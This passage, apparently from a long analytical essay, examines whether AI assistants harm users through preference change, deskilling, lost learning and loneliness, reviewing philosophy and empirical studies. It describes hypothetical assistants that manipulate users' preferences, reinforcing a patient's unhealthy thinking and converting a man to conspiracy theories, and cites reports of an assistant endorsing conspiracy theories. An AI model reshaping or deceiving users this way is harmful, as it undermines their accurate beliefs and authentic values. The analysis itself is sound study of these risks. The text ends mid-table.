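The person thinking ahead considers the total instead of the next request. White uses a similar standard for the self-torturer when he asks what plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start. But this person hasn't been through any of it yet, so knows the least, and may bind a later self who has good reasons to disagree. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also adapt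 a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only the early Derek would make him a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy.

The verdicts can be very far apart. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now rates each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each showing at +100. Let R(θ, a) be the rating that a person in state of mind θ gives to an action a. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories three times, the totals are:

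| Who judges | What to add up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob thinking ahead | R(θ at the start, a) for each showing | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at each showing | R(θ at the time, a) for each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob looking back | R(θ at the end, a) for each showing | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

An AI that maximised the middle total would convert Bob whenever it expected at least three showings, and one that maximised the bottom total would convert him even if it expected only one.

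Most people would probably side with the first Bob. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Suppose the AI plays Bob operas, which he dislikes until he has heard one and loves from then on. In this story, the Bob who looks back seems the better judge. Since the numbers don't distinguish the two stories, the verdict depends on how Bob came to change his mind, and in particular on whether he learned something true or fell for something false.

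The programmer is an easier case than Bob or Alice. In January the programmer wanted to save time and to be able to work alone. By December they have lost skill and gained information, but they still want both. If they had known in January exactly how the year would affect them, they would probably have agreed with their later self. Alice, however, could know every fact about her diet at every stage and still change her mind about how much it matters.

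### When regret misleads

To regret a year is to compare it with a year one didn't have, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

Valerie, a participant in the study by Beacock and colleagues, said that AI freed time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Someone in her position could soon see long lunches as normal and forget where the time came from, while a lost skill is more likely to come as an unpleasant surprise.

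The model of the programmer's year shows how this could produce a false alarm. If lost practice adds at most half an hour to a task, always delegating still saves about 250 hours overall across 500 tasks. But a programmer who tries a task by hand notices only that they have become half an hour slower, and may regret the whole habit because nothing reminds them of the hours it saved.

A person can just as easily fail to regret a harmful habit. If lost practice adds three hours to a task, a programmer who always delegates spends two hours more on each task than they used to. Working by hand would now take even longer, so they see no reason to regret delegating unless they remember how quickly they once worked.

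So regret and harm can come apart. If harm means being worse off, by the things one cares about, than one would have been with less or different use, there are four combinations:

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | A programmer loses two hours a task, finds out, and wishes they had delegated less | A programmer notices the lost half hour but not the 250 hours saved |
| No regret | Alice eats badly and no longer minds | Someone has forgotten long division and owns a calculator |

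Only the first of these fits the pattern as defined. People like the contented Alice fall outside it, although hers may be the most worrying case.

Some evidence suggests that real users can be in her position. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in conversations with the assistant Claude, including expressions of regret. People who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude often regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed expressed continued belief instead of regret, which makes sense, since nobody can regret a false belief while still holding it. The study could only find regret expressed in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone who felt it later or never told Claude.

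Being glad of a choice afterwards doesn't prove that it was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. She can correctly predict that if she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it. But she can also predict that if she waits, she will be glad she waited. If later gladness settled what she should do, she both should and shouldn't have a child now.

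Harman also describes a drug that warps people's judgement, so that they make terrible choices and are happy with them. Their later gladness is unreasonable and easy to dismiss. A harder case is a person who would become tougher and more respectful of authority by joining the army reserves in peacetime. They don't care for those traits now but would value them afterwards, without being deceived about anything. Harman argues that even this predicted gladness isn't a good reason to join.

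Someone who gradually comes to prefer a chatbot's company to their friends' may enjoy their evenings, but that enjoyment doesn't show whether the change was good or bad for them.

### Could a better standard replace regret?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what an AI should aim at when it can change a person's preferences, and find flaws in all of them. One standard uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This rules out counting Alice's soothed contentment as success, but it also gives the AI no credit for helping someone grow in ways they wouldn't have alone.

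Carroll and colleagues also propose their own standard, which allows the AI to influence a person only if every self the person might become would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. This standard requires the AI to leave Bob alone. But if the selves disagree enough, it forbids the AI from doing anything, and a useful tutor or therapist could fail it. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

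One could also count harm whether or not the person regrets it. Somebody would then have to decide that Alice is worse off even though she says she isn't. They might be right, but the same authority would let them overrule people who had thought carefully and changed their minds. Relying on regret avoids this but misses some real harm. It works best when, as with the programmer, the person's aims have stayed the same and they have a fair idea of what the alternative would have been.

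### Does anyone endorse a compulsive request?

With compulsive use, it is doubtful whether the person endorsed the requests even at the time. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but, as Rostbøll explains, he doesn't want to want it. He can therefore say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take it (quoted in course notes from Pomona College).

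The willing addict approves of his craving. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt's third addict, the wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him.

Someone might decide at midnight to stop talking to a chatbot, then open it again at two in the morning, wanting a reply and knowing it will keep them up for another hour. Taken literally, the definition of an endorsed request covers this one, since the person sincerely wants it fulfilled and knows its immediate effects. But the unwilling addict also sincerely wants the drug. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he acts on his own desires whatever he does, but on Frankfurt's view his will isn't free.

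It would be too strict to count a request as endorsed only if the person also approves of wanting it. The programmer never considered whether they wanted to want functions written, so on that subject they were more like the wanton, but it would be strange to conclude that they hadn't endorsed the requests. A more reasonable test is whether the person objects to the desire while acting on it, as the person at two in the morning does and the programmer didn't.

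By that test, deskilling fits the pattern well, but compulsive use fits only in part. A compulsion may well begin with many evenings of chat that the person didn't object to, and this early stage fits because the person endorsed each step but regrets the compulsion they add up to. Once the person is struggling against the wish to open the app, the conflict is present in each request, before they look back on the year as a whole.

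A willing user has no such conflict and no regret, so the pattern doesn't cover them. But an assistant could end an unwilling user's struggle by persuading them to stop minding, much as Alice's assistant did. Frankfurt's account gives some reason to be suspicious of that. In the passage the Pomona notes quote, he suggests that people whose will agrees with their higher-order wishes can still feel unfree if they realise that the agreement isn't their own doing.

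### Using regret in advance

People who can foresee regret may be able to act on it before the harm is done. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who enjoys wine with dinner and also wants to work afterwards. A second glass would undermine the work, so they adopt a policy of having only one. During dinner, however, they would rather have a second, just this once.

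Bratman thinks that what a person values at the time normally outweighs an earlier policy, because the policy was itself based on what they valued. But the person deciding whether to have a second glass also knows that they would regret it and be glad if they stopped at one. People who make plans usually identify with how they will see things later, so Bratman thinks foreseen regret can take away the authority of the momentary preference and refusing the glass can be rational.

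A programmer could decide to write every fourth function by hand, then prefer to delegate that one too on a busy Thursday. Unlike the second glass, one more delegated function doesn't spoil anything that evening, and the programmer can correctly predict that they won't regret it. White describes Bratman's answer to the same difficulty in the case of the self-torturer: she should expect to regret abandoning her plan, because keeping to it is her best chance of avoiding a slide into terrible pain. This answer is convincing for a programmer who has given up such resolutions before, but less so for one who really would return to the policy on Friday.

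Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, raises a more basic objection. Suppose you are about to join a cult that you know will "reprogram" you to hate your parents. You still love them, so you plan to spend a week with them first to make that clear. You expect to feel lasting regret about that week once the cult has changed you, but this is no reason to cancel the visit. Hinchman concludes that the regret that matters is what you would feel from a point of view that continues the thinking behind your plan, whether or not you will ever hold that view.

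The objection applies to an assistant that might change what its user wants. A person who expected to become so attached to a chatbot that they would regret their evenings with friends shouldn't stop seeing friends now. The objection doesn't rule out the programmer's expected regret, because that regret comes from someone who still wants what they wanted in January.

Hinchman also distinguishes disappointment with a result from regret about having trusted one's own earlier intention, the kind that makes people ask what they were thinking. A programmer who couldn't have known what delegating would do has no reason to ask that, but can still judge that the year went badly, which is all the pattern requires.

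### Glasses, calculators and satellite navigation

Perhaps the worry makes too much of ordinary dependence. Many people can't read a road sign without glasses, do long division without a calculator or find a friend's house without satellite navigation. They know this and are glad to have the help. In fifty years, programmers may feel the same way about having AI write functions. Today's regret would then be limited to people who were good at a skill just before it stopped mattering.

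This is the strongest objection, and for many skills it is probably right. Needing a tool isn't bad in itself, so anyone who worries about dependence has to explain which kinds are bad.

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the skill was integral to seeing accurately, judging what matters or acting on their values. Someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered.

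The programmer's loss is probably like losing the ability to navigate by the stars if they have forgotten how to write standard code but can still read it and spot mistakes. Malouf, who struggled with a simple coding test but kept a sense of how a program should fit together, seems close to this. But if the programmer can no longer tell whether a function is correct, their only reason to believe it works is that the assistant says so. They have lost some of their ability to see accurately, even if they never regret it. We would need experiments to learn how long people remain good at checking code after they stop writing it.

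The ability to judge what matters is less obviously at risk. The programmer can still decide that an app shouldn't record its users' locations, whoever writes the code. But they may have trouble carrying out that decision if they can't follow the code well enough to notice that it records locations anyway.

The part of the test about acting on one's values gives different answers for different people. A programmer who codes only to earn a living may lose nothing they value. For one who cares deeply about craftsmanship, or about being free to take a job where AI tools aren't allowed, the same loss is disempowering. Sharma and colleagues limit this variation by counting only deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences, but an outsider still can't apply the test without knowing what the programmer cares about.

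The distinction also leaves out some ordinary losses. A programmer who wastes two hours on every task may see, judge and act well, and still have good reason to regret the wasted time.

It is most useful for skills people don't usually think of as skills. Someone who always has an assistant write their replies to their sister may lose practice at working out what they want to tell her. Using a calculator for long division doesn't change the right answer, but what someone wants to tell their sister depends on what they think and feel about her, and an assistant can write a fluent reply even if they never work that out.

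## Does getting help from AI weaken people's own skills?

Researchers can test whether people lose a skill, though whether the loss matters depends on what the person cares about. Studies have looked for three effects: people may put less effort into the next task just after getting help, they may never learn unfamiliar work that they get help with, and they may lose a long-held skill through disuse, as the programmer did. Randomized experiments have found that people who get help can fail to learn, and have found some signs of reduced effort within minutes of the help ending. Only observational studies and interviews have examined the loss of long-held skills, and the two best studies disagree.

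### Fifteen minutes of fractions

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States online for three experiments and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems. Everyone could skip any problem, and pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

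The people who had used AI did much worse on the last three problems, but the comparison was flawed. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The AI group therefore kept weak members who would have been removed if they had worked alone, and it would probably have scored lower even if using the chatbot hadn't affected anyone's performance.

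The second experiment, with 667 people, dealt with this by giving everyone three easy problems to solve alone before the chatbot appeared. The researchers excluded those who solved none of them, and this time they lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group working alone. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked examples, and removed both the sidebar and the chatbot before the test. A third experiment used the same design for reading comprehension. Its 201 participants answered five practice questions for the SAT, an American college admission test, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it.

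| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI earlier | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

For fractions, the second experiment is the better guide. It found a gap of 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first, so the uneven dropout probably produced a good part of the original result, though the researchers had also changed the warm-up and the sidebar. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The gap remained, at 7 points, when Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three opening problems.

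The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker than the paper's title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggests. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first experiment, which had the dropout problem, and in the reading experiment, but not in the second experiment, which was the largest of the three. Skipping also explains at most about half of the drop in scores in each experiment, even assuming people would have correctly solved every extra problem they skipped.

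Missed practice may account for much of the rest. By the time of the test in the second experiment, the people without AI had just worked through eleven fraction problems on their own, and many in the AI group had not. A person can fall behind this way without being any worse at fractions than they were fifteen minutes earlier. Annoyance may also have played a part, since losing a chatbot that could give every answer is more disappointing than losing a few worked examples.

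All of this happened within about fifteen minutes, and the test came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the drop would last for hours or days. They cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. But those students were learning new material, whereas most adults have seen fractions before.

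### Learning something new

The evidence for missed learning is stronger, partly because it comes from a real school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave nearly a thousand high school students access to AI tutors for mathematics. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. It ran for four ninety-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

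One group of students practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to protect learning by giving hints. Both programs ran on GPT-4. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When all the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as that group.

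During practice, the GPT Base group got more answers right than the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues think these students were using the program as a "crutch". They learned less of what the sessions were meant to teach, but didn't lose any mathematics they already knew.

Something similar happens to working programmers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 people who wrote code in the language Python at least once a week. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind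 Trio and could read and find errors in code that used it.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with AI scored about half on the quiz and the group without it about two-thirds. The gap was widest on finding errors. Shen and Tamkin saw in the screen recordings that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. Experienced programmers also learned less with AI. People without it scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

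The AI group finished only slightly faster, and the difference could easily have been chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The exercise may also understate how well people learn with AI when they want to learn, because the participants were hurrying through a job for a flat fee of $150.

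Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their no-AI group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools, but some may have done so anyway. Those participants' scores would partly reflect what a chatbot could do, which could have made the difference between the groups look larger or smaller than it was, depending on who used the tools.

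In both learning studies, people used chatbots and had to ask for help one question at a time. Programmers now often hand a whole job to an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way because they no longer have to think about what to ask.

### Hints or answers

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. At the end of their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. About 61% said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints skipped 5% and solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had never had AI.

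Asking for answers may not have caused the damage, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to ask for answers or hints. People who choose to copy answers may be less interested in fractions to begin with. All the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, which is some evidence against this, but there were only three, and they were easy enough that even someone bored by the exercise could have solved them.

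The results suggest that the groups differed from the start. The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the group that never had one. Both groups worked alone, so the chatbot can't have made the first group better at fractions. The people who ignored it were probably keener or more able than average. If so, those who chose to copy from it may have been less able or less willing to try.

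Liu and colleagues also compared people's final scores with their scores on the opening problems. Scores fell by 11 percentage points among people who got answers from the AI and stayed level among people without AI. The final set included harder problems than the opening set, so the drop may not mean that people lost ability. The people who had practised probably improved enough to make up for the extra difficulty, and the people who copied answers probably didn't.

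Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users by what the recordings showed:

| What the programmer did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
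| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny (the 86% is the average of two people), and again people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Still, the gap between the bottom three rows and the top three is very wide, and it isn't explained by whether people wrote the code themselves. Some of the best and some of the worst scorers asked the assistant to write the code, but they differed in whether they then asked about that code. Handing over everything saved two and a half minutes compared with asking only about concepts.

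The school trial is more convincing on this point because Bastani and colleagues decided which students got GPT Base and which got GPT Tutor. Their result is good evidence that the design of an assistant can prevent most of the missed learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hints. Students did far better on practice problems with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. Withholding answers alone would hardly have raised their practice grades, so the two programs probably differed in other useful ways.

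Hints written by AI can also teach people more than they would learn with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. People who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got none. People who got hints written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference could have been due to chance. So the finding that AI help weakens learning applies to some ways of helping, particularly handing over finished answers. An adult with a deadline often wants a finished answer, so deciding whether an assistant should ever offer a hint instead involves both design and respect for what the person asked for.

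### Losing a skill one already has

The programmer could write functions well in January. To find out whether skilled people like this lose their ability, researchers need to test them without AI before and after a long period of using it. The best-known study of this kind comes from medicine, and the AI in it isn't a chatbot.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

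The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in the job. If the tool caused the drop, about six in every hundred patients had a growth missed that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

The study can't establish that using AI caused the drop. It didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. The earlier examinations were mainly in autumn and the later ones in winter, with somewhat different patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything else that might have changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,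 hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only this one study offering direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way.

A second study, which shares the author Yuichi Mori with the Polish one, has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

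The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Their apparent lasting improvement disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations, since some did very few in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but they found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

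The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. For adenomas in Poland, the figure was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian numbers are therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate but are consistent with a smaller one. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed the effect if doctors accustomed to AI mainly overlook small growths. And AI had made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they were using it, which suggests that they didn't rely on it much and so had little reason to get worse without it.

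*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of cancer specialists, involving 42 people at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The AI drafts a plan for how much radiation to deliver and where, and the staff review and adjust it. The researchers interviewed participants, ran workshops and watched them think aloud as they worked.

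Planning became 15% faster, and the plans became slightly better. But a specialist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. After some months, a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the planning specialists said they had become slower at planning by hand. One of them said she would struggle to keep up with her cases if the system went away.

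*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, cites this study as empirical evidence that professional judgement can weaken without practice. The study is much better evidence of how such a decline might feel than of how large it is. Ehsan and colleagues relied mainly on what people said about themselves, and people can be wrong about whether they have slowed down. The closest thing to a test was an informal exercise in which a couple of specialists made a plan from scratch. They took longer than they used to, but there was no comparison group and the researchers give no times. The researchers also added a feature partway through that let staff see how and why colleagues had departed from the AI's plans, and participants said this helped them stay sharp.

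Nobody has yet shown by experiment that using AI causes people to lose a skill they have had for years. It is plausible, though, because people get worse at things they stop doing. A proper test would randomly assign experienced people to work with or without AI for months, then measure both groups' skills without it, but few employers would agree to keep half their staff away from AI for that long.

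### Do the losses grow with use?

The programmer's story depends on repetition, but none of these studies repeatedly tested the same people without AI as they continued to use it. The studies therefore can't show losses building up.

Liu and colleagues suggest how it might happen. Someone used to getting answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. That makes them more likely to ask for help next time, which shifts their expectations further. They also get fewer chances to find out what they can do alone. This resembles melioration, since each request makes the next one more attractive. The experiments lasted only one short session, so the researchers couldn't follow the process beyond its first step.

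The interviews with cancer specialists come closest to a record of change over time. Ehsan and colleagues spoke to people in the first few months, around the middle of the year and near the end, and heard vague unease turn into specific complaints about lost speed and confidence. But repeated interviews and group workshops about skill could make people more likely to notice a decline, or to imagine one. Some participants also tried to keep their skills. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another started a weekly bet in which the team predicted the system's output and the closest guess won a free coffee.

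There is also some evidence the other way. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) combined many studies of generative AI in university teaching and found that AI's effect on learning didn't differ significantly between shorter and longer periods of use. If harm built up steadily, we might expect longer use to give worse results. This evidence is weak, because students using AI in a course are in a very different position from a programmer who delegates everything for a year.

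We also can't use these studies to estimate k, the most hours that lost practice can add to a task in the model of the programmer's year. A lower quiz score after half an hour with Trio doesn't show how much longer the next fifty tasks would take, and a programmer who needed the library again might learn the ideas they had missed in an afternoon.

### Do people regret it?

Hardly any of this research examines whether people regret the effect on their skills. Liu and colleagues measured scores and skipped problems, and a person paid a few dollars to do fractions has little reason to mind being slightly worse at them for a while. The programmers who tried Trio may never need it again, so they may have little reason to mind either.

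Shen and Tamkin asked participants how much they had learned. Those with AI gave lower ratings than those without it, though both groups had enjoyed the tasks. People therefore seem to have noticed, at least roughly, that they were learning less, although Denton and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI can give people a false sense of competence. But they may not have regretted it, since someone told to finish quickly may think it was worth learning less to do so.

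The cancer specialists had more at stake, and several were unhappy about what was happening to them. They worried about becoming "bystanders in their own practice". Most of this was fear about the future, though, and they mainly wanted time to practise by hand and a say in what to automate, while keeping the system. The hospital had also chosen the system for them. They could accept or change the system's plans, but they hadn't asked for help one request at a time, as the programmer had.

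Individual accounts such as Malouf's describe a person who made the requests freely, lost a skill and wished they had asked for less. No study has yet counted how many people would say the same.

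## Does everyday AI use leave people more alone or unable to stop?

When the programmer asks an AI assistant a question, they don't ask the colleague at the next desk. Missing one conversation hardly matters, and the programmer may be glad not to have bothered anyone, but several hundred could make up much of a person's company at work. In a randomized experiment from 2026, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, which suggests that the loss is real but small. Month-long trials of chatbots as company haven't found a clear effect on loneliness, though some users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. It is harder to know how many people are unable to stop, because researchers have measured how people use AI more often than whether they want to use it less.

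### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. The comparison group gave up AI for a day, rather than not at all, partly to make the two groups' experience of the study more alike, since people who can guess what researchers hope to find sometimes adjust their answers.

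Few of these people were looking to ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they shared with the researchers.

The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants differed from one another at the start of the study.

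| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No, but close |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | No |

A drop of 0.10 is small. Someone who had been lonelier than half of the group would now be lonelier than about 46% of it. Mood and general well-being didn't measurably change. But in daily reports, the gap between the groups in how many people they saw widened over the two weeks, as one might expect if people were gradually finding other ways to get things done.

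Zhao and colleagues think the assistant had been taking the place of people. Deciding what to buy or how to start a project gives someone a reason to talk to a friend or colleague. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes and thought up ideas with coworkers. But only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for something the person would otherwise have got from AI, while 18.8% described seeking out company in general. A further 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. So replacing people with an assistant is probably only part of the explanation.

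The result for working time counts against the theory that AI gives people more time for friends by reducing their work. If it did, people should have worked longer without it. They may have got less done in the same hours, but the researchers didn't measure that.

The loneliness result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference as large as the one during the two weeks would still appear about 3% of the time, and the researchers had planned the study to detect an effect three times as big. When a study only just detects an effect, its estimate tends to be too high. Dropout was also uneven, with about 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group not completing the last survey of the main study, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the second only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when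 they adjusted for the uneven dropout.

The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 is weak evidence that the benefit grew. By the follow-up, 29% of the original participants had dropped out, and the 0.16 comes from a single survey, while the 0.10 is an average over the two weeks.

The time people said they spent on AI each day made no difference to how much stopping reduced their loneliness, although the heaviest users should have gained most if loneliness builds up with each request. Loneliness did fall more among people who had held their accounts for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over the years. That would fit a slow accumulation, in which someone first stops asking a colleague about spreadsheets, then about holidays, and finally has no reason to visit their desk. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how long people had held their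 accounts, and those who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

The experiment may also understate AI's overall effect on social life, because only the participants gave up their assistants. Their colleagues and friends presumably kept theirs. If a whole office had stopped using AI, colleagues would have brought questions to the participants too. When the programmer stops asking a colleague questions, that colleague also loses a conversation, without having chosen to.

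It isn't clear whether these people wanted to use AI less. They had all agreed to abstain for $40 a week, but someone might accept that offer to cut down or just for the money. Anyone who valued AI at much more than that would have declined, so the study leaves out the people most attached to it. Two weeks after the ban ended, those who had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the others and feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. That could mean some of them had decided they were better off with less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly.

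Most participants had probably never connected their loneliness with their assistant. It is hard for people to notice a change this small in themselves, and someone who asks AI for a recipe instead of asking their aunt can't know what else she would have said. People can regret losing touch with their friends without regretting the requests that contributed to it.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

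*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers assigned each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had them discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. In the revised version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

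Everyone in that trial had a chatbot, so we can't learn from it whether having one at all makes people lonelier. People who talked for an hour when the researchers asked for a few minutes may already have been lonely.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked more closely at what a friendly manner does. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that goes with behaving like a companion: joking, claiming feelings and experiences, sharing confidences and showing an interest in the user. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a multiple of this pattern. The multiplier, λ (lambda), ranged from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and asked them to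 talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study was designed partly to separate what psychologists call liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

At the first session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. But the main measure of wanting, how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended, rose over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version also finished the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

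The consumer with too much caviar at least turns to hamburger once the caviar tastes no better. Some of these users seem not to have had that protection. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by how their own liking and wanting had changed over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
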